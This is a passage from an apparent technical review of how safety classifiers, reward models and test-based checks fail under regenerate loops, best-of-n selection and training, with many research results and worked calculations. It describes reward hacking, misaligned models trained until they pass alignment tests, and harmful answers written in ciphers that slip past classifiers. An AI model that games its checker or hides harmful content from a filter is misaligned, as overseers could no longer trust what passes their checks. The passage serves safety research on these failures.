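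Using the original tests as both the checker and the benchmark would have hidden all of this, as happens in any loop scored by its own classifier.

The earlier calculation with their model of easy and hard tasks put the best number of tries at three or fewer. Their measurements on real programs also favored a small number of tries. They gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

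As the number of tries rose, the share of accepted programs that were wrong climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and nobody has explained the difference. The slower rise would justify many more tries when mistakes do little harm. A retry limit that suits one generator may therefore be wrong for another.

Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the wrong programs that had passed. One rounded decimal numbers to integers, which the original tests never caught because they contained only integers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Across the whole set, wrong programs that passed also followed style instructions, such as how to name variables, less well than correct programs did. Wrong outputs that pass can thus have recognisable features that the checker does not test, and a second checker that tests different features might catch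 some of them.

The better standard also had errors. The team dropped 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a fault in how the extended tests handled large numbers. Keeping those tasks would have made the original tests look worse than they were.

### Answers that take many attempts

The theory of retry limits predicts that an answer accepted after many rejections is more likely to be wrong, because the prompt is probably hard. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested this prediction on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one of its solutions. Human experts and two language models then judged a random sample of the accepted solutions. The table gives the percentage that each found wrong.

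| Attempts needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The experts counted about half of the solutions that took five to eight attempts as misses. Rao and colleagues describe such solutions as lucky guesses, which reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning. Counting these as misses is stricter than counting only wrong final answers, which helps explain why even the easiest group has a miss rate of 28%.

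They also prove that the share of misses should rise under a simple model. Suppose the checker accepts every right solution and a share ε of wrong ones. If a problem's pass rate is exactly 1/N, so that a pass takes N attempts on average, then

wrong share of accepted solutions = (N − 1) × ε / (1 − ε)

With ε = 5%, the formula gives 5% for N = 2, 16% for N = 4 and 37% for N = 8. The experts' figures rise far less steeply. One likely reason is that the number of attempts in a single run doesn't reliably indicate a problem's true pass rate, since an easy problem sometimes takes five tries by bad luck. Miss rates may also vary between problems. The formula correctly predicts an increase with N, but a team could not use it to set a retry limit.

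The two language-model judges produced the same trend as the experts but detected only a quarter to a half as many wrong solutions. A team that replaces human review with a second model may be able to tell whether the unsafe share is rising but not how large it is.

In another experiment, Rao and colleagues deliberately made the checker wrong by replacing the correct answer with 0 for 20% of the problems. For those problems, the checker would normally accept only wrong answers. The model produced an answer matching a false key 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. More attempts gave it more chances to produce the particular wrong answer that would pass. Similarly, if a prompt has no safe answers, an unlimited loop eventually produces an unsafe one that the classifier misses.

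### Stronger models and an unchanged checker

Iyengar, at Microsoft Research India, reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had collected. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this miss rate rose almost perfectly in line with the model's accuracy. At first this seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that a smaller share of a stronger model's accepted programs were wrong.

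Both are true because they are shares of different totals. The miss rate is a share of the wrong programs, and a strong model writes few of those. In the table, each model writes 1,000 programs and the tests accept every correct one. The miss rates are Iyengar's, but the numbers of correct programs are assumptions for illustration.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs, all accepted | 100 | 850 |
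| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 14 | 47 |
| Miss rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 12% | 5% |

The strong model's wrong programs are 20 times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable. The difference in pass rates may arise because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, whereas a weak model's often fail on the first test.

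A classifier's miss rate depends on the model that generates the answers as well as on the classifier. Suppose a new version of an assistant writes unsafe answers half as often, but the classifier misses them at three times the rate because they are subtler. The unsafe share of accepted answers would rise by about half, even though a larger share of all answers would probably pass the classifier. Iyengar recommends measuring a checker's errors again whenever the generator changes.

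If the checker gives a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers by how good they seem, on wrong mathematics answers from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When he set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. Guard models also produce scores, so their thresholds can be adjusted in the same way, but this requires labelled answers from the new generator.

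The best threshold also depends on how many tries the system allows. Iyengar studied a system in which a language model checked a software agent's patches. With one try, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. With two tries a lenient threshold worked best, and with four or more a stricter one did. These results measure problems solved rather than safety, and a safety filter with one try still protects users when it blocks a good answer.

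### Checkers that share blind spots

One way to reduce misses is to take a majority vote among several checkers. If three guard models each miss 10% of unsafe answers, a majority vote misses only 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still misses 10% when all three miss the same answers. The miss rate of the three-model vote in *Self-Mined Hardness* could fall anywhere between these figures, or even slightly outside them.

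Iyengar measured this overlap for eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised those figures to 53.4% and 95.5%, and left the accuracy of the final answers almost unchanged.

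On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure worked well. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points.

Iyengar gives an exact condition for when extra votes lower the accuracy of accepted answers. When many candidates are available, this happens if the votes multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right answers. On MATH-500, the factors were 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones, and on GPQA they were 0.75 and 1.07. The condition applies to each question separately, and nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 problems but raised it on enough of the others to leave the average flat.

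Voting reinforces the majority verdict, so it corrects occasional errors by individual judges but makes a shared error more certain. A safety team can find out which kind of error it has by collecting answers that people have labelled unsafe and counting how many of its guard models accept each one. If most of the misses got past only one model, a vote will help.

Generators also tend to fail on the same problems, so switching to a second model when the first one fails helps less. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B each solved the same 38 of 128 mathematics problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two models should have raised accuracy by 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

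Keeping the highest-scoring answer instead of taking a vote gave equally mixed results. When the score combined many weak checkers, this method reached 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. The method relies on the highest scores being accurate, but those are where heavy selection on a reward model tends to go wrong.

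### How unevenly unsafe answers are spread over prompts

The harm that retries add depends on how many prompts have a high chance of an unsafe answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured that chance for 313 harmful requests, such as writing an email that tricks people into giving their bank details. The requests were not specially worded to get around the models' training. The team drew 10,000 unfiltered answers to each request from five small open-weight models, and an automated judge decided which were harmful.

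| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one standard answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of these models, nearly every request looks safe in a normal test, but many requests have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The figures in the right-hand column may include harmless answers that the judge flagged by mistake, because taking the worst of 10,000 answers also selects for those mistakes. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The differences between models suggest that the judge's errors do not explain all of the flagged answers, but 74% is not a reliable count of the requests that people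 would agree produced harm.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. When Qwen2.5 7B was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 0.02% for the original question and 45% for the rewording with the highest estimate. For Phi-4, rewording the same question raised the chance from about one in a million to 19%. These are extreme cases, since each is the highest of 25 estimates, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

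Plain sampling would be too slow to estimate such small probabilities, so the team used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This gives little weight to harmful answers that the original model would rarely write. The estimates were about as accurate as those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples.

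The residual-share formula converts these differences into the share of accepted answers that would be unsafe. If a classifier misses 5% of unsafe answers and rejects 10% of safe ones, about 1 in 90,000 accepted answers from Qwen2.5 7B would be unsafe for the original xenophobia question, compared with 1 in 23 for the reworded one. This assumes the classifier is equally accurate on both wordings, which nobody has tested.

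Retrying adds little risk for requests with a tiny chance of a harmful answer, which behave like the easy prompts described earlier. The worrying requests are those the model seldom refuses, and a test set with one wording of each question can easily miss them. Angell and colleagues show that estimates for 30% of their reworded requests predicted fairly well how bad the worst of the rest would be. A team could use the same approach to estimate how many hard prompts its traffic contains, if the test prompts resemble what its users ask.

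### How far the results from code apply to safety

The arithmetic of retries is the same for any checker that accepts or rejects outputs, but the effect sizes measured in code and mathematics may not carry over to safety.

Safety differs from code mainly in that a safety system can always give an easy correct answer by refusing. A weak model can't produce a working program just by being cautious, so it may write hundreds of wrong programs before a right one. An assistant that has learned to refuse harmful requests can produce a safe answer on nearly every draw. Wrong answers should therefore make up a smaller share of accepted outputs in safety than in code, except on prompts where that training fails.

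The checkers also fail differently. Each programming task has its own tests, so a weak set affects only that task. A safety classifier covers every prompt, so a blind spot for ciphers or an unusual language affects all prompts of that kind, and a user who finds it can exploit it again. Stroebl and colleagues studied tests that never rejected a correct program, whereas guard models often reject safe answers.

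Results also vary widely among safety experiments. Wachi and colleagues found that 9.1% of the answers Llama Guard 3 accepted on harmful prompts were unsafe, roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times the failure rates that Ziegler and colleagues estimated for ordinary stories. The two studies differ in the kind of prompt, the threshold and the match between classifier and generator, so the gap reflects those conditions more than progress in filters.

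The figure of 9.1% also comes from a second classifier, not from people, and the studies above suggest that such a figure could be too low or too high. In mathematics, experts found two to four times as many misses as language-model judges did, because the judges failed to detect subtle errors. In the toxicity study, most of the texts that scored high after strong filtering were harmless. A second classifier is likely to undercount unsafe answers when they are common and hard to recognise, and to overcount them when they are so rare that its false alarms outnumber them.

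## Experiments on keeping the highest-scoring of many outputs

A regenerate loop uses the classifier's score only to accept or reject outputs, while best-of-n also uses it to rank them. Given the same n draws, score and threshold, both methods pass or both fail, because each needs only one accepted draw. Their pass rates are therefore identical, but users may see different answers.

The table compares a loop with two extreme versions of best-of-n on the hard prompt from the earlier calculation, where 95% of draws are unsafe and the classifier misses 5% of unsafe answers and rejects 10% of safe ones. Every unsafe answer the classifier misses scores worse than every accepted safe answer in one version, and better in the other.

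| Draws | Requests that pass | Unsafe deliveries, first pass | Unsafe deliveries, best-of-n, misses score worse | Unsafe deliveries, best-of-n, misses score better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 51% | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 51% | 1% | 99% |

The miss rate is 5% in every column, but best-of-n can be much safer or much more dangerous than the loop, depending on where the misses fall in the score range. The miss rate and pass rate don't show where they fall.

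### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

Give each possible answer a percentile u between 0 and 1, according to how its score ranks among everything the model would write for that prompt. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence from the original distribution is the average logarithm of that density:

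KL divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the winner.

| n | Winner's average percentile | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 nats |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 nats |

With first-pass selection, the divergence cannot exceed −ln s, which is 2.4 nats on the hard prompt. With best-of-n, it reaches 2.4 nats at about 28 draws and then rises by nearly 0.7 nats with each doubling of n.

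The formula is exact if two draws never tie. But language models can write the same answer twice, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is then only an upper bound. For a safety score, the bound can be far above the true value. Suppose a model gives the same stock refusal 90% of the time and the classifier scores it best. Best-of-256 then returns the refusal almost every time, which moves the distribution by only 0.1 nats, while the formula gives 4.55.

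### Errors that slow the gain and errors that cancel it

Suppose an answer's score equals its true safety plus an error, and higher is better for both. Let safety and error be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A high score is then equally likely to come from either, so on average half of the winner's score is safety and half is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables with zero means:

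expected safety = score × (variance of safety) / (variance of safety + variance of error)

Under this rule, more selection always helps, but the score increasingly overstates the result. A different example replaces the normal error with a rare, large one. The scorer rates 999 answers in 1,000 correctly and gives the remaining one a score of 10, regardless of how safe it is.

| n | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true safety, normal errors | Winner's true safety, rare large errors |
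|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The second scorer is more accurate on typical answers, with a root-mean-square error of 0.3, compared with 1 for the first. It also selects better answers from up to a few hundred draws. But 5,000 draws almost always include an answer whose score is far too high, and that answer is selected. The selected answers are then no safer on average than a single random draw.

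An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. With light-tailed errors, a very high score usually requires both good safety and a favourable error. With heavy-tailed errors, one huge error can account for the whole score, so a high score is weak evidence of safety. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation of this effect, with up to 65,536 draws and 100 trials per setting. The true value of the highest-scoring draw kept rising with normal errors, but it never rose significantly above zero with errors from the Lévy distribution, which is heavy-tailed enough to have infinite variance.

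### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models, using reward models as the scorers. Paying human raters to check thousands of selected answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the ground truth.

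They then used the gold model to label pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of these comparisons, holding back 10% for testing. For each prompt, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated n answers, and the gold model scored the one the proxy had scored highest.

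As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to a single draw fitted

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using up to 1,000 draws, and then tested it as a prediction for up to 60,000.

The formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 16 draws, for example, four draws would already give 83% of the greatest possible gain. A third of that gain would be gone at 256 draws, and all of it would be gone at about 4,200. Stopping too early is therefore less risky than drawing too many outputs.

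Gao and colleagues link α mainly to ordinary noise, as in the example with normal errors. They attribute the eventual fall, and most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where extra length helps.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under heavy selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference. The effect of data was less regular than that of size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law for the effect of data.

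A larger language model did not make the problem worse. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. This design counts shared mistakes as correct, so the proxies may look better than human judges would find them. The experiment also used a general preference score, so a safety classifier's α and β could be quite different and can't be determined from these results.

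### How many draws are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall without assuming a particular error distribution. Best-of-n selection makes any one answer at most n times as likely. If the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary answers is ε², its mean squared error on the selected answers is therefore at most nε², and its average error is at most ε√n. For a root-mean-square error of 1 point on a 100-point scale, the average error on selected answers is at most 4 points at n = 16 and 16 points at n = 256.

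The full bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good alternative has two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other, √(nε²), grows with n. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss does grow at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The best n balances the two terms and depends on the prompt, so a single setting for all traffic will be too low for some prompts and too high for others.

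The best achievable guarantee also depends on how rare good answers are, which a coverage coefficient measures. If the aim is to return a random safe answer, this coefficient is 1 divided by the share of draws that are safe, which is 1.02 for the easy prompt and 20 for the hard one. The guarantee worsens with the square root of this coefficient, so the same scorer error weakens it over four times as much on the hard prompt.

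The proposed remedy is a form of pessimism, in which the system relies less on scores that favor unusual answers. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, then draws one according to these weights. A strength setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, so extra draws no longer add pressure toward high scores.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model.

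| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Heavy selection hurt only with the smallest reward model, and pessimism gave no advantage with the two largest. The comparison also somewhat favours pessimism, because the team used the best strength setting for pessimism but left n fixed at 8,192 for the plain method.

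### Tuning the strength of selection

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the n at which the true score peaks. It requires a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, which it uses to estimate how the true score varies with the proxy score.

The team can also use a softened version of best-of-n, keeping n large and adjusting a parameter λ. This version draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

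Khalaf and colleagues first tested this with errors they inserted. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the true score fall as the proxy score rose, but only among the top-scoring answers. When this change affected the top 5%, softened selection with the best λ gave a true score about 10% higher than plain best-of-n at around 50 or more draws.

In a second test, they followed Gao and colleagues' design, using small proxies trained on the preferences of a larger reward model and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some proxies were trained on data in which a quarter of the preferences were wrong. When the true score rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, they could find the peak by tuning, but when a proxy's scores ran opposite to the true scores throughout, the best setting was no selection.

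The algorithm relies on a theorem that the average true score of the winning answer changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true score, which is too general. Suppose an answer at percentile u of the scorer's ranking has a true score of u − u^10 + ½u^100. For the highest-scoring of n answers, u^k averages n/(n + k), so the average true score is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.53 at n = 3, 0.31 at n = 50 and 0.46 at n = 1,000. It changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the true score itself changes direction at most once as u increases, which is plausible for many scorers. A safety team should still test a wide range of n instead of assuming that the first peak is the only one.

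For safety, the true scores would have to come from people or from a much better judge. They would also have to cover enough top-scoring answers, because a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about four from the top 0.4% by score, where a typical best-of-256 winner lies.

### Judging best-of-n by how often it wins

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend plain best-of-N. They argue that an average true score often means little, because people usually compare answers instead of assigning numbers. They measure success by the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen answer beats a random draw from the same model, with ties counting half, and the scorer's error by how often it ranks a pair of answers wrongly.

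On this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that can only sample and score, up to a logarithmic factor. This is consistent with the result from Huang and colleagues, whose worst cases involve rare answers with extreme true values. Such answers can change an average a lot, but each counts as only one win or loss.

That makes the win rate a poor measure when some failures are much worse than others. An answer that leads to a fatal overdose would count the same as one that is slightly unclear. But if the only labels are safe and unsafe, the two measures agree. Raising the share of safe answers from 90% to 95% gives a win rate of 52.5%, and each further percentage point of safe answers adds half a percentage point to the win rate.

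Performance measured by win rate still falls when n is too large, because the part of the bound that comes from ranking errors grows in proportion to n. Sriraman and Block therefore offer a variant that draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M of scores. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks at random from the best 100. Raising N further only locates the top tenth more precisely, so performance no longer falls as N grows. They expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this property is not needed, because M also requires tuning. They support the variant with proofs but report no experiments on it.

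This variant closely resembles a regenerate loop. An unlimited loop whose threshold accepts exactly one answer in M also delivers a random draw from the top 1/M. But a safety classifier applies the same threshold to every prompt, so the share of answers it accepts varies, while the variant fixes the share and lets the threshold vary. Fixing the share creates a new safety problem. Only 5% of draws on the hard prompt are safe, so at least 80% of the top quarter would be unsafe even with a perfect scorer. A system using the variant would still need an absolute threshold and the option to refuse.

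### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

If scorers fail mainly on answers unlike those they were trained on, a system could detect such answers and lower their scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Because the network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score. The method requires no human labels.

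They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the penalty only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also applied it to the harder problems in MATH-500 and to BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Score alone, at its best n | Score alone, n = 512 | Score with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
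|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, keeping the answer that the reward model scored highest out of many produced almost no correct answers. The penalty improved results on every test, but on the two harder ones the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model.

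Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety but did not test it there. The method favors familiar answers, which helps when the model's typical answers are good but may not when most are unsafe. On the hard prompt, 95% of draws are unsafe, so a rare safe answer might get a larger penalty than the familiar dangerous ones. The result would depend heavily on which answers are used to train the penalty. Training it only on safe answers might avoid this problem, though it could also penalize unusual but harmless answers.

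Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models (an ensemble). In the example with normal errors, the best of 256 answers had an average safety of 2.0, against 2.8 with a perfect scorer. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise average safety to 2.5. If the scorers shared half of their error variance, it would reach only 2.2, and adding more scorers could not raise it above 2.3. This agrees with Iyengar's mixed results from combining many weak checkers.

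### Best-of-n with an independent safety check

These experiments all measured general preference or correct reasoning, but Wachi and colleagues measured safety. In their experiment with Llama Guard 3 as the filter, they drew up to 256 answers to each harmful prompt from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and kept the accepted answer that a reward model ranked highest. They judged the safety of the kept answers with a separate classifier from HarmBench, a public set of safety tests.

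The unsafe share of delivered answers was 9.1% with one draw. With 256 draws, it rose to 13.4% under the Beaver reward model and fell to 6.8% under the Skywork reward model. Both runs used the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels, so the difference comes entirely from how the two reward models ranked the answers that passed the filter.

Wachi and colleagues separated two ways an unsafe answer can be delivered. Either no safe answer passes the filter, or one passes but scores lower than an unsafe answer. At 256 draws, the first case made up 1.6% of deliveries with either reward model, while the second made up 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Extra draws made it easier to find a safe answer, but Beaver often gave an unsafe one a higher score.

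In one simulation, about one in 40 accepted answers was unsafe, and the reward model's errors were five times as large on unsafe answers as on safe ones. With 8,192 draws, the highest-scoring answer was unsafe 99.96% of the time.

Pessimistic selection gave mixed results in the language-model experiment. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to the single-draw level. With Skywork, 8.7% of the answers it delivered were unsafe, more than with plain best-of-n, because it limits the effect of good rankings as well as bad ones, and Skywork's ranking happened to favour safe answers. Pessimistic selection also cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted.

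These percentages leave out prompts for which every draw failed the filter. More draws make such prompts rarer, so the number of unsafe answers per request must have risen by more than the Beaver figures suggest. With Skywork, that number may have risen even though the unsafe share fell.

This experiment used the safety score only to filter outputs and a different score to choose the winner. A system that maximises the safety score itself could behave differently. Welbl and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fell back to the least toxic of four continuations, but four draws are far too few to reveal a decline that begins only with more draws.

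For larger n, the outcome probably depends on which answers the classifier scores as safest. If those are plain refusals, heavy selection would produce more refusals, and true safety would level off near its maximum while the assistant became less useful. If some harmful answers score better than a refusal, perhaps because they are written in a cipher that the classifier scores as harmless text, true safety would eventually fall. A team could find out which case applies by having people read the few hundred highest-scoring answers from a very large pool.

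## Experiments on training a model against a fixed classifier

Regenerate loops and best-of-n choose among answers that the generator would write anyway. Training uses the classifier's verdicts to change the generator's weights, so the model can start writing kinds of answer it almost never wrote before. It may learn to write safer answers, or unsafe ones that the classifier misses. The second outcome is reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended goal. The pass rate rises either way, so only a separate judge can tell the two outcomes apart.

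### Discarding failed models and training on the test

Suppose a laboratory has many ideas for building an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended, and one idea in ten works. The laboratory has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, but 90 of the 900 misaligned models also pass. If the laboratory discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes, the model it keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

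Suppose the laboratory trains each model to pass the test. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably produce that change. Every model then passes, so a pass no longer helps distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, and the chance that a model is aligned may still be 10%. The test's error rates apply only to models that were not trained to pass it.

Bayes' rule covers both cases:

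odds that a passing model is aligned = (odds before the test) × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Discarding leaves both factors on the right unchanged, while training can change either of them.

Discarding models that fail a test achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several good tests can make up for aligned models being rare. In the original example, a model that passed two independent tests of the same quality would have a 90% chance of being aligned. However, tests can share blind spots, as guard models do, so they may not be independent.

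The 50% figure also assumes that each new model is an independent draw, but ideas from one laboratory may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but the chance falls to 10% if one model fails before another passes, and to 1.2% if two fail first. A laboratory that keeps trying without limit always ends with a passing model, and that model is aligned only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. The remedy, as with hard prompts in a regenerate loop, is to limit the number of tries.

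Training on a test is sometimes better than keeping it out of training. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the laboratory would be more likely to end up with an aligned model than if it discarded models that failed, even if every model then passed. This could happen if the test improves a model's alignment early in training, before the model is capable enough to pass without being aligned. Training on the test may also be the only affordable choice. Discarding takes an average of 5.6 models in the first example, which would be very expensive for large models, though the same number of draws is trivial when sampling sentences.

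In one idealised case, discarding and training even give the same result. Many training methods penalise the model for moving away from its original distribution, by an amount β times the KL divergence. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and training finds the exact best trade-off. The new probability of each answer is then

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / (a constant that makes the total 1)

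Training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the relative proportions of accepted answers don't change and the residual unsafe share is still um/s. On the earlier hard prompt, β = 0.1 would raise the pass rate from 9.25% to 99.96%, but 51% of the accepted answers would be unsafe, the same share as in the resampling loop.

Real training differs from this ideal mainly because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns to refuse on some prompts and this carries over to others, hard prompts can become safer than any filter could make them. If it learns to hide harmful content from the classifier on some prompts, that can carry over too. A filter can multiply an answer's probability by at most 1/s, but training without a strong penalty has no such limit.

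A tuning loop falls between discarding and training. The team discards versions that score worse, but it builds each new version on the last one it kept, often after reading the failures. Forty keep-or-drop decisions carry little information about a classifier's blind spots, whereas the training runs of Ball and Haupt used about 63,000 scores, from 7,880 prompts with eight answers each. A team could still exploit the classifier without meaning to, for example by adding a closing line that improves the score. An automatic optimiser that rewrites instructions over thousands of scoring calls is closer to training. The statistical bounds on adaptive reuse don't cover the risk of exploiting the classifier.

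### Training a model to avoid the threshold

Ball and Haupt expect training against a filter to make answers drift towards its threshold, so they reward answers for staying away from it. They start from a theorem about the combined value of the generator and filter. As an answer's unsafe score rises, the value of delivering it never increases and the value of blocking it never decreases. If the threshold is where these two values are equal, and the filter always takes the more valuable action, then the system's value is lowest at the threshold.

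Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer with score t is unsafe with probability t, and that a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Delivering the answer is then right with probability 1 − t, and blocking it is right with probability t. At a score of 0.5, the filter is right half the time whether it delivers or blocks. It is right 95% of the time when it delivers answers that score 0.05 or blocks answers that score 0.95.

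The training reward follows from this:

reward = helpfulness score + |t − 0.5|

The second term of the reward is zero for an answer scored at the threshold and rises to 0.5 for one scored at either end of the scale. A plainly dangerous answer therefore gets as much reward from this term as a plainly safe one, because the filter is expected to catch the dangerous answer.

Ball and Haupt trained four models from Alibaba and Google with this reward, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the fixed classifier. The training prompts were 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 directly harmful questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, scored the answers that users would see. Blocked answers counted as harmless and unhelpful. The table gives the average harmfulness score, where 0 is harmless.

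| Generator | Untuned | Threshold term plus helpfulness | Threshold term alone | Prompt-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

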